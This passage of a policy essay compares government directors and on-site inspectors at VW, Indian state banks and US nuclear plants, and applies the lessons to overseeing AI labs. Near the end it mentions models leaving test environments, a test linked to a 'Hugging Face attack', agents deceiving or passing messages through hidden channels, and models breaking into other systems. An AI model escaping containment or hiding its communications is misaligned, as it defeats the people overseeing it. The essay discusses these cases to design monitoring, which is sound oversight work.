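Weil first heard of the fraud on the evening of September 19, from the main news programme on German public television, according to *18 oder 19 September*, his government's written answer to the state parliament (Niedersächsischer Landtag). If so, American officials knew about the fraud more than two weeks before Weil, who was a director of the company.

According to another such answer, *Wie ernst und intensiv nahm Ministerpräsident Weil seine Aufsichtsratstätigkeit bei VW* (Bode and Mielke, 2017), the supervisory board's inner committee and the shareholders' representatives discussed poor sales in the United States but had no hint of the fraud before September 18. These are the government's own statements about its premier, so they are not independent evidence.

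Ferdinand Piëch, who chaired the supervisory board until April 2015, reportedly told prosecutors that an informant had warned him about the software that February, and that the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, had assured him the warning was unfounded. Weil's government denied that Piëch had shared the warning with the premier. It also doubted his story because the people he named as sources had reportedly disowned it.

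In April 2015 Piëch publicly distanced himself from Winterkorn without giving a reason. Weil said he was unpleasantly surprised, and the inner committee, which included Weil, declared Winterkorn the best possible chief executive. Piëch resigned, and Winterkorn did the same five months later, after the fraud became public.

Weil had asked Piëch several times to explain his remark, but Weil's government would not tell parliament the outcome, because directors must keep board discussions confidential. This rule can prevent voters from judging what a politician did on a board, even though the politician is accountable to them in principle.

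### The speech that Volkswagen saw first

On October 13, 2015, Weil made a statement about the scandal to the state parliament. DW's *Weil says VW vetted Dieselgate speech* (2017) reports that his office confirmed sending a draft to Volkswagen's chief lobbyist and lawyers beforehand. The practice became a national story in August 2017, when a newspaper quoted a Volkswagen employee who claimed the company "rewrote and watered down" the speech. The employee added that "this was no fact check", according to The Star's *German state premier on defensive over close ties with VW* (2017).

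Weil defended himself four days later in *Rede des Niedersächsischen Ministerpräsidenten Stephan Weil zur Selbstauflösung des Niedersächsischen Landtages* (Weil, 2017), a speech to the same parliament. He said his government had asked the company only for legal or factual objections, at a time when a careless public statement could have done great damage. The final text still criticised Volkswagen harshly, with words such as "manipulation" and "serious mistakes". Parliament had known about the check for more than a year, and the lobbying watchdog LobbyControl saw nothing wrong with it. He suspected that the story was part of an election campaign, because it appeared within 48 hours of the news that a defection had cost him his majority.

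Much of this is reasonable, since Volkswagen faced lawsuits in the United States and any director would have been wise to consult lawyers before speaking about them. But Weil was addressing parliament as the head of a government, and parliament was supposed to hold him to account for his work at Volkswagen. He justified the check by his duty to protect Lower Saxony from harm, which here also meant protecting the company he was criticising. He therefore had a conflict of interest even if Volkswagen did not soften his speech.

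Lower Saxony's dependence on Volkswagen did not prevent all enforcement. In 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig, a city in the state, fined the company €1 billion, which went to the state. But by then American regulators, whose government owned no part of Volkswagen, had already exposed the fraud.

### Would other directors have noticed?

The Treasury could have asked its directors to see every investigation into a fatal defect, just as it made an exception to its promise to stay out of management for the share offering, but it chose not to. Seeing those investigations would have been compatible with a rule against choosing car models or saving particular plants.

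Lower Saxony paid much closer attention to Volkswagen. In *Unterrichtung des Niedersächsischen Landtages zu aktuellen Entwicklungen bei Volkswagen*, Weil (2016) called it by far the state's most important company. Well over 100,000 people in Lower Saxony worked for Volkswagen, and many towns relied on its taxes. These ties would have given the ministers a strong reason to keep quiet about any fraud they discovered, but they apparently discovered none, so the scandal does not show whether they would have kept quiet. The effect of these ties is easier to see in Weil's handling of the speech than in the failure to detect the software.

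One reply is that the private directors missed the same facts. At GM, several directors from the old company's board stayed on and learned no more than the directors the Treasury chose. At Volkswagen, the other directors included members of the Porsche and Piëch families, who had far more money at stake than Weil, and employee representatives with contacts throughout the factories. Privately owned carmakers have also hidden or overlooked dangerous defects. In 2000, Congress passed the law that required early warning reports after deaths in Ford vehicles with Firestone tyres.

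So the seats may have made no difference, and neither scandal is good evidence that state directors make companies less safe. But the reply is also a problem for supporters of government seats, because the businesspeople at GM and the ministers at Volkswagen had no better information than their colleagues. Even if they cared more about the public, they had nothing to act on.

### How a warning could have reached a director

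At GM, the size of a settlement decided how far a case went up the company. It would have been better to decide this by the facts of the crash. GM could have required its lawyers to tell the board about every death in which an airbag failed without explanation and every warning of punitive damages. The first warning would then have reached the directors in autumn 2010, more than three years before the recall and probably while the Treasury still owned 60.8% of the company.

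The directors would not have learned the cause from the law firm, which wrote only of an "anomaly" in the airbag system. To find it, they would have had to order an independent examination. In 2013 the expert for the victim's family found the cause by taking switches apart and comparing them, which GM could have done in 2010.

The report would also have had to reach the board without going through the engineers, who did not think stalling was dangerous, or the lawyers who settled the cases. After the recall, General Motors appointed a vice-president for vehicle safety, added 35 safety investigators and promised a separate risk committee on the board. NHTSA also required the company to set up a procedure for employees to report suspected defects quickly.

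An employee hotline might have helped less at Volkswagen, because some of the people who understood the software were hiding it. The company's correspondence with American regulators was a better source. If Volkswagen had sent the whole supervisory board every regulator's letter about emissions, along with the company's replies, Weil and Lies could have learned in 2014 that road measurements contradicted the laboratory tests. They could then have asked outside engineers to drive a few diesels with measuring equipment on board, as a small university team had already done.

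An AI developer could adopt both rules. Its board, or a safety committee like OpenAI's, could receive all correspondence with CAISSI about dangerous abilities, and a report within a day whenever a model leaves its test environment. That report would have to be automatic, because staff can misjudge which incidents are serious. OpenAI's responders saw no need to stop the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and GM's engineers decided that a stalling car was not a safety problem.

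## Regulators inside Indian banks and US nuclear plants

One director on the board of each state-owned Indian bank usually comes from the regulator, whereas none of the government-chosen directors at General Motors or Volkswagen worked for the agency that regulated the company. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank and banking supervisor, puts forward a serving or retired officer for each board. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant and keeps them out of its management. Both systems have missed serious problems. The RBI had an officer on the board of Punjab National Bank during a fraud of about $2 billion, and the NRC had inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while acid ate through the lid of its reactor.

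### A central banker on the board

India nationalised its largest private banks in 1969 and 1980. State-owned banks made up about 70% of the industry in 2017, according to the Standing Committee on Finance's *Banking Sector in India* (2018), a report to the Indian parliament. The 1970 nationalisation law, as amended (India Code), gives each board one government official and one person experienced in regulating or supervising banks, whom the government nominates on the recommendation of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI).

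The RBI told the committee that its nominees have the same main role as other directors. They must see that the bank is well managed and that proposals follow normal banking practice, the law, and the instructions of the government and the RBI, which employs the nominees.

The nominee also helps decide on loans. The Ministry of Finance's *Regulation of PSBs* (2018), a minister's answer to parliament, explains that the nominee sits on the management committee, which uses the board's powers to approve loans above a certain size. Suppose the committee, with the nominee's vote, lends a steelmaker 10 billion rupees and the steelmaker later stops paying. RBI supervisors must then judge whether the bank was careless and how large a loss it should record. If they are harsh, they criticise a colleague, but other banks will suspect favouritism if they are lenient. The bank's managers can also point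 out in their defence that the RBI's own officer agreed to the loan.

Since 2006 the RBI has also been able to appoint additional directors to these boards when it thinks the public interest or depositors' interests require it. This is closer to an emergency power than to an ordinary seat. The additional directors serve for up to three years at a time, but the RBI can remove them whenever it chooses. The law protects them from liability for anything they do in good faith.

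### Why the RBI wanted to leave

A committee chaired by P. J. Nayak, a former head of Axis Bank, examined the arrangement. The RBI's *Report of The Committee to Review Governance of Boards of Banks* (2014) accepts the principle that a regulator should stay off bank boards so that it does not share in management decisions. The RBI had already asked the government for permission to withdraw.

The committee nevertheless recommended keeping the RBI's nominees on the boards of state-owned banks until the government had given those boards real independence, which the committee expected to take two to three years. Many of the boards were weak and divided, and people in the industry widely believed that the nominees steadied them, because other outside directors listened to their views. Once the boards were independent, the RBI would keep directors only at troubled banks.

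Business Standard reports that the RBI had withdrawn its nominees from private banks that were financially strong and well managed, partly to let their boards decide independently. To do the same at state-owned banks, it needed the government's agreement. Raghuram Rajan, then the RBI's governor, asked for it in August 2016, and his successor, Urjit Patel, asked repeatedly. BloombergQuint's *No RBI Nominee Should Be On Boards Of State Owned Banks* (2018) reports that Patel told a parliamentary panel in June 2018 that the nominees should leave both the loan committees and the boards. The government refused. Business Standard's editorial *Conflict of interest*, published in August 2018, called the refusal unfortunate.

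The ministry listed the RBI nominee's place on the loan committee among the RBI's "wide-ranging" powers over state-owned banks. The RBI considered the place a conflict of interest and wanted the same powers over these banks that it had over private ones. Patel (2018) pointed out in *Banking regulatory powers should be ownership neutral* that the RBI could dismiss a private bank's managers but not a state-owned bank's. Because only the government could remove them, chief executives of state-owned banks could tell the press that RBI restrictions would not change much.

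The RBI could appoint observers at private banks and send officers to their board meetings, but it told the Standing Committee that it lacked this power at state-owned banks. There, the law gave it a director who voted and shared responsibility for the board's decisions, although an observer would have learned much the same without voting.

### The fraud at Punjab National Bank

Punjab National Bank (PNB) was India's second-largest state-owned bank. The fraud used letters of undertaking, guarantees that let an Indian importer borrow from another bank abroad. If the importer fails to repay, the issuing bank must. Staff at PNB's Brady House branch in Mumbai sent false letters through SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use, without entering them in PNB's accounting system. The two systems were not connected, so PNB had guaranteed large debts that did not appear in its books.

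Zee Business' *PNB fraud*, a Reuters story about the bank's 162-page internal inquiry, dates the first false guarantees to March 2011, and more than 1,200 followed. The inquiry did not explain why a deputy manager had unlimited authority when anything above about $37,000 should have needed a superior's approval. The loans went to companies controlled by the jewellers Nirav Modi and Mehul Choksi. Both have denied wrongdoing, and the manager's lawyer said his client was not guilty. The RBI (2018) first referred to a fraud of $1.77 billion, and the figure later rose to 140 billion rupees, about $2 billion.

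A clerk could have exposed the scheme in a day by comparing the SWIFT messages with the accounts, as the bank's rules required. In 2017 the regional office received only two of the branch's twelve monthly reports on these comparisons but still certified that the branch complied. Senior inspectors visited ten times between 2010 and 2017 and reported no problems. The bank limited postings to three years, but the manager stayed for seven and was not moved even after three transfer orders. According to PNB, the fraud came to light after he retired, when his successors asked the jewellers' companies for security and the companies replied that they had never had to provide any.

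### What the board saw

The RBI told the ministry that PNB's directors "had no means to be aware of these irregularities", because they depended on what managers told them and no audit report had mentioned them. One of those directors was an RBI nominee. Business Standard's *Punjab National Bank announces appointment of director* (2016) records that Rabi Mishra, head of an RBI staff college, replaced another nominee, B. P. Kanungo, in April 2016, five years after the first false guarantee.

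The RBI's conclusion is probably right, since even a suspicious director would have found nothing in the accounts. But the RBI was judging a board that included its own officer, the conflict of interest that Rajan and Patel had wanted to end. BloombergQuint's *RBI On Nirav Modi Fraud* reports that the RBI also told parliament the board was responsible for strong internal controls, so the RBI's nominee shared that responsibility.

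In November 2016 the RBI told every bank to strengthen its SWIFT controls, get its board's approval by February 2017 and check all SWIFT transactions since the start of 2015 against its books. PNB said it never received the instruction, although every other bank confirmed receipt, according to Business Standard. The RBI's nominee was better placed than the other directors to notice that the item was missing from the board's agenda but, as the head of a staff college, might not have known about the instruction either. No public account shows whether the nominee noticed or asked.

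The RBI could have checked for itself, but it had stopped inspecting branches unless a bank's audit reports contained warning signs. India had more than 116,000 bank branches, and Patel argued that no regulator could be "in every nook and corner" of banking. So when PNB told the RBI in August 2016 that it had followed an earlier instruction on SWIFT, the RBI did not discover that PNB's assurance was false.

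The government dismissed two of PNB's executive directors and its former chief executive, who had moved to another state-owned bank (BloombergQuint's *Government Sacks Two PNB Executive Directors In Connection With Nirav Modi Fraud*). None of the three was an RBI nominee. According to The Wire, a later RBI inspection found that the board's audit committee had not widened the bank's audits even after the fraud.

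### The seat in 2026

The RBI still has nominees on bank boards. The *Reserve Bank of India (Commercial Banks – Governance) Directions* (November 2025) keeps them and the government's official off the committee that handles nominations and pay. It also requires state-owned banks to record each director's observations and dissents, which should make it easier to establish what a nominee said about a bad decision. The current RBI nominee at Punjab National Bank, Uma Sankar, has worked for the RBI since 1993 and joined the board in July 2023, according to the bank.

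The reform the Nayak committee was waiting for has not happened. In September 2025 an official told Business Standard that the government opposed letting the banks' boards choose their own independent directors. Rediff's *Public Sector Banks Face Boardroom Vacancies* (2026) found that most of the boards had only two or three such directors in May. The committee's practical argument for keeping the nominees is therefore about as strong as it was in 2014. A temporary seat can easily become permanent if it makes up for a weakness the government does not want to fix.

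### Inspectors with a desk at the plant

The NRC began posting resident inspectors to nuclear plants in 1978 and extended the programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. It normally assigns at least two to each site, where they work full-time. They read the control room's logs, attend planning meetings, watch equipment tests and walk through the buildings. Specialists from the regional office visit to check specific areas of work, such as radiation protection or welding.

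Federal regulations require the plant's owner to give resident inspectors an office and, once they meet the security and radiation rules, "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular employees. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. Residents can open a cabinet or question a technician on the night shift, whereas an RBI nominee reads what managers put in the board papers.

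Residents cannot operate the plant or give orders to its operators. If they see a danger, they tell the shift manager and call the regional office. The NRC can then issue an order, which can take effect immediately. Often it does not need to, because each licence already lists conditions under which the plant must shut down. If both emergency diesel generators fail, for example, a typical licence allows two hours to repair one before the operators must begin shutting down the reactor, so the resident only has to establish that the generators don't work.

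For less urgent problems, NRC staff estimate how much the failure raised the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core:

| Colour of finding | Increase in the yearly probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

The owner normally just corrects a green finding. A white or worse finding brings extra inspections, and the owner can contest it at a meeting with NRC managers before it becomes final. The agency can also issue a notice of violation, a fine or an order. It publishes most inspection reports, so a local newspaper can check what the resident inspectors found.

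### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor found a hole in it about the size of a football. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and dissolved more than six inches of steel. A stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick, which was not designed to hold pressure, was holding back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly and depended on its emergency systems.

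The plant had shown signs of the leak for years. Rust and boric acid clogged the filters of radiation monitors, and staff had to clean the air coolers repeatedly. A photograph from a refuelling shutdown in 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the resident inspectors knew about several of these signs but did not recognise what they meant. Nobody had trained them properly in boric acid corrosion. The site also had only one resident inspector for about a year in the late 1990s.

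The resident inspectors did not need more authority, because the plant's licence allowed no leakage through the walls of the reactor's pressure system. Proof that the lid was leaking would have forced the plant to shut down. Lack of knowledge was a bigger problem than lack of access, although nobody could examine the lid closely while the reactor was running.

NRC headquarters had asked owners of reactors like Davis-Besse to inspect their nozzles by the end of 2001, and that autumn its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until the end of March 2002, and the NRC accepted a compromise date of February 16. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's costs had strongly influenced this decision, but the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected that conclusion. FirstEnergy later admitted that its employees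 had knowingly given the NRC false information about past inspections, much as PNB had wrongly told the RBI that it had followed instructions.

The plant stayed shut for two years, and the NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million. An internal NRC task force made 51 recommendations, and the agency's managers accepted all but two. The NRC ordered regular inspections of reactor lids, trained its inspectors in corrosion, and began to track vacancies among resident inspectors. It also told resident inspectors to read every new entry in a plant's list of problems and to look for patterns twice a year. The search for patterns addressed the main failure most directly, because each sign at Davis-Besse had looked like a minor maintenance problem on its own.

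### What residents do find

Most of what NRC inspectors find is minor. The GAO counted more than 4,000 findings between 2001 and 2005 and reported that about 97% were green, the lowest level of safety significance. This could mean that inspectors catch problems early, that the plants were mostly safe, or that inspectors concentrate on what is easy to find. The total also includes findings by visiting specialists.

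Individual cases are more persuasive. In a 2011 report, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, described one at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. The owner found a fault in a safety system at one reactor but said the other two were fine. NRC inspectors kept questioning this until the owner tested the other two reactors and found the same fault in both. A director who met the managers four times a year could hardly have kept up that pressure.

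Results also depend on who is inspecting. In 2013 the GAO found that plants in the western region had more than two and a half times as many lower-level violations per reactor as plants in the south-east. The western plants were probably not that much worse, so inspectors in different offices probably applied different standards. Raw counts of findings are therefore a poor measure of either safety or the inspectors' diligence.

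### Capture at close quarters

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency begins to serve the industry it regulates. It can also happen to an individual inspector who works at one plant for years, becomes friends with its engineers, sends children to the same school as theirs, and starts to accept their explanations. The NRC therefore limits resident inspectors to about seven years at a site. It also bars its employees from owning shares in nuclear companies on a published list.

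US banking provides stronger evidence that on-site staff can lose their independence from the firms they oversee. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which posts examiners inside the largest banks, asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, why it had missed the problems that led to the financial crisis. His report described examiners deferring to the banks and to their own superiors. In 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published recordings secretly made by Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner posted at Goldman Sachs. In them, her colleagues discussed how to avoid antagonising the bank. The New York Fed rejected her account, and a court dismissed her lawsuit over her firing without deciding whether her account was true.

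Rotating examiners would not have solved the problems Beim described, because examiners also held back to please their managers. At Davis-Besse, too, the clearest evidence of undue concern for the company involved NRC headquarters rather than the resident inspectors. An agency that wants independent inspectors has to support them when acting on their findings would cost the company a lot of money.

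### The NRC loses some of its independence

The president has gained more control over the NRC since early 2025. An executive order in February 2025 required independent agencies to submit major rules to the White House for review. A second order, on May 23, applied only to the NRC. It set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, called for a smaller staff, and required the agency to rewrite its regulations by November 2026. It also required the NRC to revise its reactor oversight programme to reduce unnecessary burdens. The resident inspectors' right of access is set by regulation, so the commission could rewrite that too.

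Three weeks later, Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. The law limits dismissals to the same grounds that S. 4825 would set for its own commissioners.

Supporters of the changes argue that the NRC had become so slow and expensive that it prevented the construction of safe, low-carbon power stations. This may be true of licensing, and a faster review is not necessarily worse. But inspection could suffer, because resident inspectors who see a commissioner lose his job might expect less support for a finding that shuts down a plant.

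The government also has a financial interest in the industry. In October 2025 it announced a partnership with Brookfield and Cameco, the owners of Westinghouse, which designed many American reactors. The government agreed to arrange financing for at least $80 billion of new Westinghouse reactors and to help with their permits. Once it commits to building them, it is entitled to 20% of Westinghouse's cash distributions above $17.5 billion. If Westinghouse is worth at least $30 billion by January 2029, the government can require it to go public, and the government's interest becomes a right to buy stock worth 20% of the company's value above $17.5 billion. The announced terms do not mention a board seat.

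If Westinghouse were valued at $30 billion, that right would be worth about $2.5 billion. If a safety problem then cut the company's value by 10%, to $27 billion, the right would be worth $1.9 billion, a loss of 24%. The threshold therefore makes the government more sensitive to bad news than an ordinary shareholder.

The NRC holds none of this interest, and its inspectors gain nothing from it. But the NRC must approve new Westinghouse reactors, and the president, who can dismiss the NRC's members, leads a government that has promised to help with the permits. This conflict between owner and regulator has grown even though the government has gained no board seat. Britain separated its aviation regulator from NATS to reduce the same kind of conflict.

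### A seat and a desk compared

| | RBI nominee director | NRC resident inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Board papers and managers' answers | The whole site, its records and its staff, every day |
| Power | One vote, including on large loans | No vote or power to give orders, but the NRC can order a shutdown |
| Risk of capture | Shares responsibility for decisions that the RBI later judges | Grows close to plant staff, or defers to cautious superiors |
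| Protection against capture | Exclusion from one committee and recorded dissents | Limited postings, a ban on certain shares and published reports |
| Accountability | To the bank as a director, although the government nominates and the RBI recommends | To the NRC, with an inspector general and Congress reviewing its work |

A resident inspector is better placed than a nominee director to find danger, because the inspector can look for evidence that managers have overlooked or hidden. Davis-Besse shows, however, that access does not guarantee that an inspector will find it. A nominee director has a direct say in decisions but loses much of a regulator's detachment by using it.

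### What an evaluator in an AI lab would need

An evaluator inside an AI developer should therefore work like a resident inspector and have no vote on releases. If the evaluator approved a model that later helped someone attack a power grid, the evaluator's agency would have to investigate its own employee's decision.

The right of access would have to cover internal work as well as releases.

| What the evaluator should see | What it could reveal |
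|---|---|
| Records of every job on the company's computers, compared with its list of approved training runs and tests | Work that nobody reported to the safety team |
| Network traffic from test environments | A model reaching the internet or another company's systems |
| Complete records of what AI agents did, rather than samples chosen by managers | Deception, or agents passing messages through a hidden channel |
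| Incident reports, including closed ones | Warnings that staff judged to be minor |
| Original test results, with the right to repeat tests on a version without safeguards | Weak tests or selective reporting |
| Private conversations with engineers, testers and incident responders | Doubts that staff left out of a written report |

The comparison in the first row is the AI equivalent of checking SWIFT messages against PNB's accounts. It works even if the people running a secret or careless test write nothing down, because the computers record the job automatically.

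OpenAI's responders advised letting the test behind the Hugging Face attack continue. An evaluator with access to incident reports could have challenged that advice, but might also have agreed with it, as the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse accepted clogged filters. Each lab would need at least two evaluators with different skills, such as network security and model behaviour, who could call on outside specialists.

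A posting of two or three years seems reasonable. Seven years suits a reactor that changes slowly, but an evaluator's technical knowledge of AI would be out of date much sooner. Postings should overlap so that an evaluator who knows the company always works with one who is new to it. The agency must control the rotation, because PNB failed to carry out its transfer orders. Evaluators should own no shares in AI companies and should wait at least a year before working for one they inspected. These rules would make recruitment harder, since the labs can pay far more than the government.

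Money could be the tightest limit. Placing two evaluators at each of the six companies in the White House accord would take twelve people. If each cost $500,000 a year, including support, they would use $6 million of the $10 million available to CAISSI.

Their reports would also need to reach someone who could act within hours. Unlike METR's team at Anthropic, the evaluators in Amodei's proposal would be backed by the government's power to block training. The law could set some consequences in advance, as nuclear licences do. For example, if a model left its permitted environment, the company would have to stop the test at once and could restart it only with the agency's written consent. The evaluator would then have to prove only that the model had left that environment, which is much easier than persuading officials that a model is too dangerous.

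Other findings would require judgement, and an agency under political pressure could ignore them. The law could give the agency 24 hours to reply in writing to an urgent warning. If it declined to act, the warning and the reply would go to its inspector general and the relevant committees of Congress. At Davis-Besse, the inspector general examined the decision to delay the shutdown only after workers had found the hole.

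## Statistical studies of state presence and risk

A single fraud or explosion can show how a government presence failed in one company, but not how often such failures happen. Three studies instead compare hundreds or thousands of companies and facilities. One found that banks rescued by the US Treasury did better after the Treasury used its right to appoint directors to their boards. Another found that full public ownership of American power plants, hospitals and water utilities was associated with more violations. The third found more deaths at Chinese companies with political ties through former officials who ran them.

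### Why banks stopped at five missed dividends

Under the Capital Purchase Program, the Treasury invested about $205 billion in 707 banks between October 2008 and December 2009. In return it mostly received preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders get anything. The Treasury monitored a bank more closely after it missed three quarterly dividends. After five, the Treasury could ask to send an observer to board meetings, which several banks refused. After six, it could appoint up to two voting directors.

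In *The Carrot and the Stick*, Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues (2021) asked whether managers tried to avoid these directors. They used payment records from 2009 to 2019 for 569 of the banks. For each number of missed dividends, they calculated how much the total changed in the next quarter. The total rose by one if a bank missed another payment, stayed the same if it paid on time, and fell if it caught up on old payments.

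Banks with one, two or three missed dividends added 0.77 to 0.80 missed dividends on average. The average fell to 0.64 for banks with four and 0.42 for banks with five, then returned to 0.77 for banks with six. The records also cluster below the threshold of six. There were 176 cases of a bank ending a quarter with five missed dividends and 133 with six, a drop of 24%, compared with a drop of about 4% between four and five. No other penalty began at six, so the most likely explanation is that banks wanted to avoid government directors.

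A simple model in the paper shows why managers would behave this way. The manager chooses an effort *e*, which is also the probability of finding the money for the next dividend. Effort costs *ke*²/2. Until the sixth missed payment, the manager enjoys a benefit *B*, such as perks and freedom from scrutiny. The best effort after *n* missed payments is

*e* = β(*V*ₙ − *V*ₙ₊₁)/*k*

where *V*ₙ is what the manager's position is worth after *n* missed payments, and β discounts the future. One more missed payment costs the manager more as the sixth approaches, so effort rises. After the sixth, the manager has nothing left to protect and stops trying. With the values that Mücke and colleagues chose as an illustration (*k* = 6, *B* = 5 and β = 0.5), the chance of missing another payment is about 64% after four and 41% after five. Those figures are close to the real averages, but other values would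 have given a worse fit. The model also predicts that banks never pay after the sixth missed dividend, and some did.

Managers seem to have feared directors much more than observers. If they had feared observers as much, the sharp drop would have come between four and five. But managers knew they could refuse an observer, so a compulsory one might have had more effect.

The threat also seems to have made banks manage their money more cautiously. A later summary, Pezone's *The Carrot and the Stick* (2023), reports that banks with fewer than six missed payments let their capital ratios fall after the Treasury announced in 2013 that it had abandoned the policy of appointing directors. This left them with less capital to absorb losses. Mücke and colleagues' online appendix lists two directors who were appointed to a bank in February 2014, so the policy did not end completely.

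Events at Citigroup may have added to managers' fears. Its board changed in 2009 as part of a deal with the Treasury, and in October 2012 a chairman who had joined the board in that change forced out the chief executive, Vikram Pandit. Over the next two years, 15 banks that were eligible for government directors bought back the Treasury's shares, compared with two in the previous two years. They had another reason to buy back the shares, since the dividend rate rose from 5% to 9% after five years. But buybacks fell among banks that were not eligible for government directors, even though they faced the same increase.

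### What changed after the directors arrived

162 banks became eligible for government directors, but the Treasury appointed directors at only 16. It hired search firms to find candidates and chose 26 people, many of them experienced bankers. Only four of the 16 banks received a director with a background in public service. Of the 19 directors whose committee work is known, ten sat on their bank's audit committee.

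Mücke and colleagues could match 12 of the 16 banks with similar banks in the programme that received no government director. They then compared how the two groups changed after the appointments.

| Measure | Change relative to similar banks |
|---|---|
| Share of loans in trouble | Down 3.4 percentage points |
| Return on assets | Up 1.1 percentage points |
| Return on equity | Up 14 percentage points |
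| Signs that managers were smoothing reported profits | Fewer |
| Capital ratios | No clear change |
| Chief executive's pay | Down about 25% |
| Chance that the chief executive left | No clear change |

The fall in pay suggests one reason managers disliked these directors. Shareholders seem to have liked them more than managers did. When the Treasury announced its first appointments in July 2011, shares in other banks that had missed dividends rose by 3% to 4% relative to banks that had paid every dividend. At least 16 of the 26 directors stayed on after their banks had left the programme, when the banks were no longer required to keep them.

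The evidence for these improvements is weaker than the evidence for the bunching. Twelve banks is a small group, and the Treasury chose which banks received directors, favouring large ones. Banks in serious trouble may also recover without help. To test for this, Mücke and colleagues also matched banks on their earlier performance, and the results held. When they compared only banks that were eligible for directors, the results for loans and profits held, but the result for smoothed profits was no longer statistically significant. In the 2021 version, they concluded that the appointments "led to" better performance. In the abstract of the version published in an economics journal, Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues (2024) more cautiously call the two associated.

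The banks' directors had an easier task than a safety director at an AI company would have. They owed their duty to the bank and all its shareholders, and bad loans hurt both the bank and the Treasury. An AI company, by contrast, may profit from a model whose dangers fall mostly on other people. The directors the Treasury chose for General Motors never heard about the defective ignition switch while the Treasury owned shares.

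The bunching is more useful for AI policy because it shows that a conditional seat can change behaviour before anyone fills it. A law could let the government appoint two directors if an AI developer misses two deadlines for safety reports. A safety agency would know immediately that a scheduled report was late, just as the Treasury knew when a dividend was missed. An escape from a test environment would be a poor trigger, because the developer could avoid the appointments by not reporting it.

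A threshold also lets companies know how much misconduct they can commit without triggering it. The banks that stopped at five had still missed five dividend payments. That is tolerable, but five cases of models breaking into other companies' systems would not be.

### Public owners break environmental rules more often

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, asked whether publicly owned facilities obey environmental law as well as private ones, and whether regulators punish them as often. Their air pollution data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Their drinking water data covered 4,277 utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

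The analysis used regressions to compare public and private facilities while holding other differences constant, including a facility's past violations, its state and the income of the surrounding county.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules in a given year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
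| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punitive measure after an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| A fine after an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement after a water violation | About 3% less likely | No |

Some differences that look large as percentages are small in absolute terms. Only about 5% of the power plants and hospitals had a serious air violation in a typical year, so a rate 20% higher means roughly one more violator per hundred facilities.

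The failures to test or report are probably the best evidence about management, because a utility can break a health limit when its river is dirty, but taking samples on time is mostly up to its staff. The same failures would matter at an AI company, because regulators depend on the developer's tests and reports.

Konisky and Teodoro suggest several reasons for the pattern. A private firm can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while the manager of a city utility may have to ask politicians for a rate increase. A fine on a public agency is paid with public money, and no regulator can credibly threaten to close a city's only water supplier. Public agencies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of legal fights over the effect of its Tellico Dam on endangered species, then won an exemption from Congress.

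When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility in the federal air pollution records, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Public hospitals and utilities may also take on harder jobs that private firms avoid, and the county data only partly correct for this. An earlier study of drinking water by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that public and private systems differed little in compliance. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the study's detailed results show several differences between the two and broadly agree with their own.

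### Is this an owner-regulator conflict?

The lower chance of a fine fits the fear that a government will go easy on a company it owns, but in most cases the government enforcing the law did not own the plant. Local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants, while state agencies and the federal Environmental Protection Agency enforced the air pollution law. These enforcers had no profits of their own to protect, so their leniency could have come from sympathy for fellow public servants or fear of a political fight.

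A better test would compare facilities whose owner and regulator belong to the same government with facilities where they don't. Konisky and Teodoro separated their results by level of government, but those for enforcement were mixed, probably because some groups were small. Their study is therefore good evidence that regulators fine public bodies less often after air violations, but only indirect evidence that owning shares makes a regulator lenient.

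The financial motive could be stronger at an AI company half-owned by the Treasury, as S. 4825 proposes. If a federal agency fined such a company $100 million, the Treasury would collect the fine but lose about $50 million on its shares. It would also bear half of any further fall in the company's market value, which could easily exceed the fine. Private shareholders would also lose money, so the company would have more reason to obey than a city water department does.

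### Former officials and worker deaths

Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied listed Chinese companies in mining, chemicals, metals, construction and oil from 2008 to 2013. They counted a company as connected if its chairman, vice-chairman, chief executive or a deputy chief executive had been at least a vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or had held a provincial or national post of similar rank. These former officials had influence with current ones, but the government had not necessarily placed them at the company.

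The data cover 1,332 deaths. Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at the others. After adjusting for size, industry, province and other differences, Fisman and Wang estimated that the death rate at connected companies was two to three times the rate at unconnected ones. In an earlier draft (Fisman and Wang, 2013), they had estimated that it was five times as high. The adjusted gap is about 0.05 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, or one extra death a year at a company with 20,000 workers.

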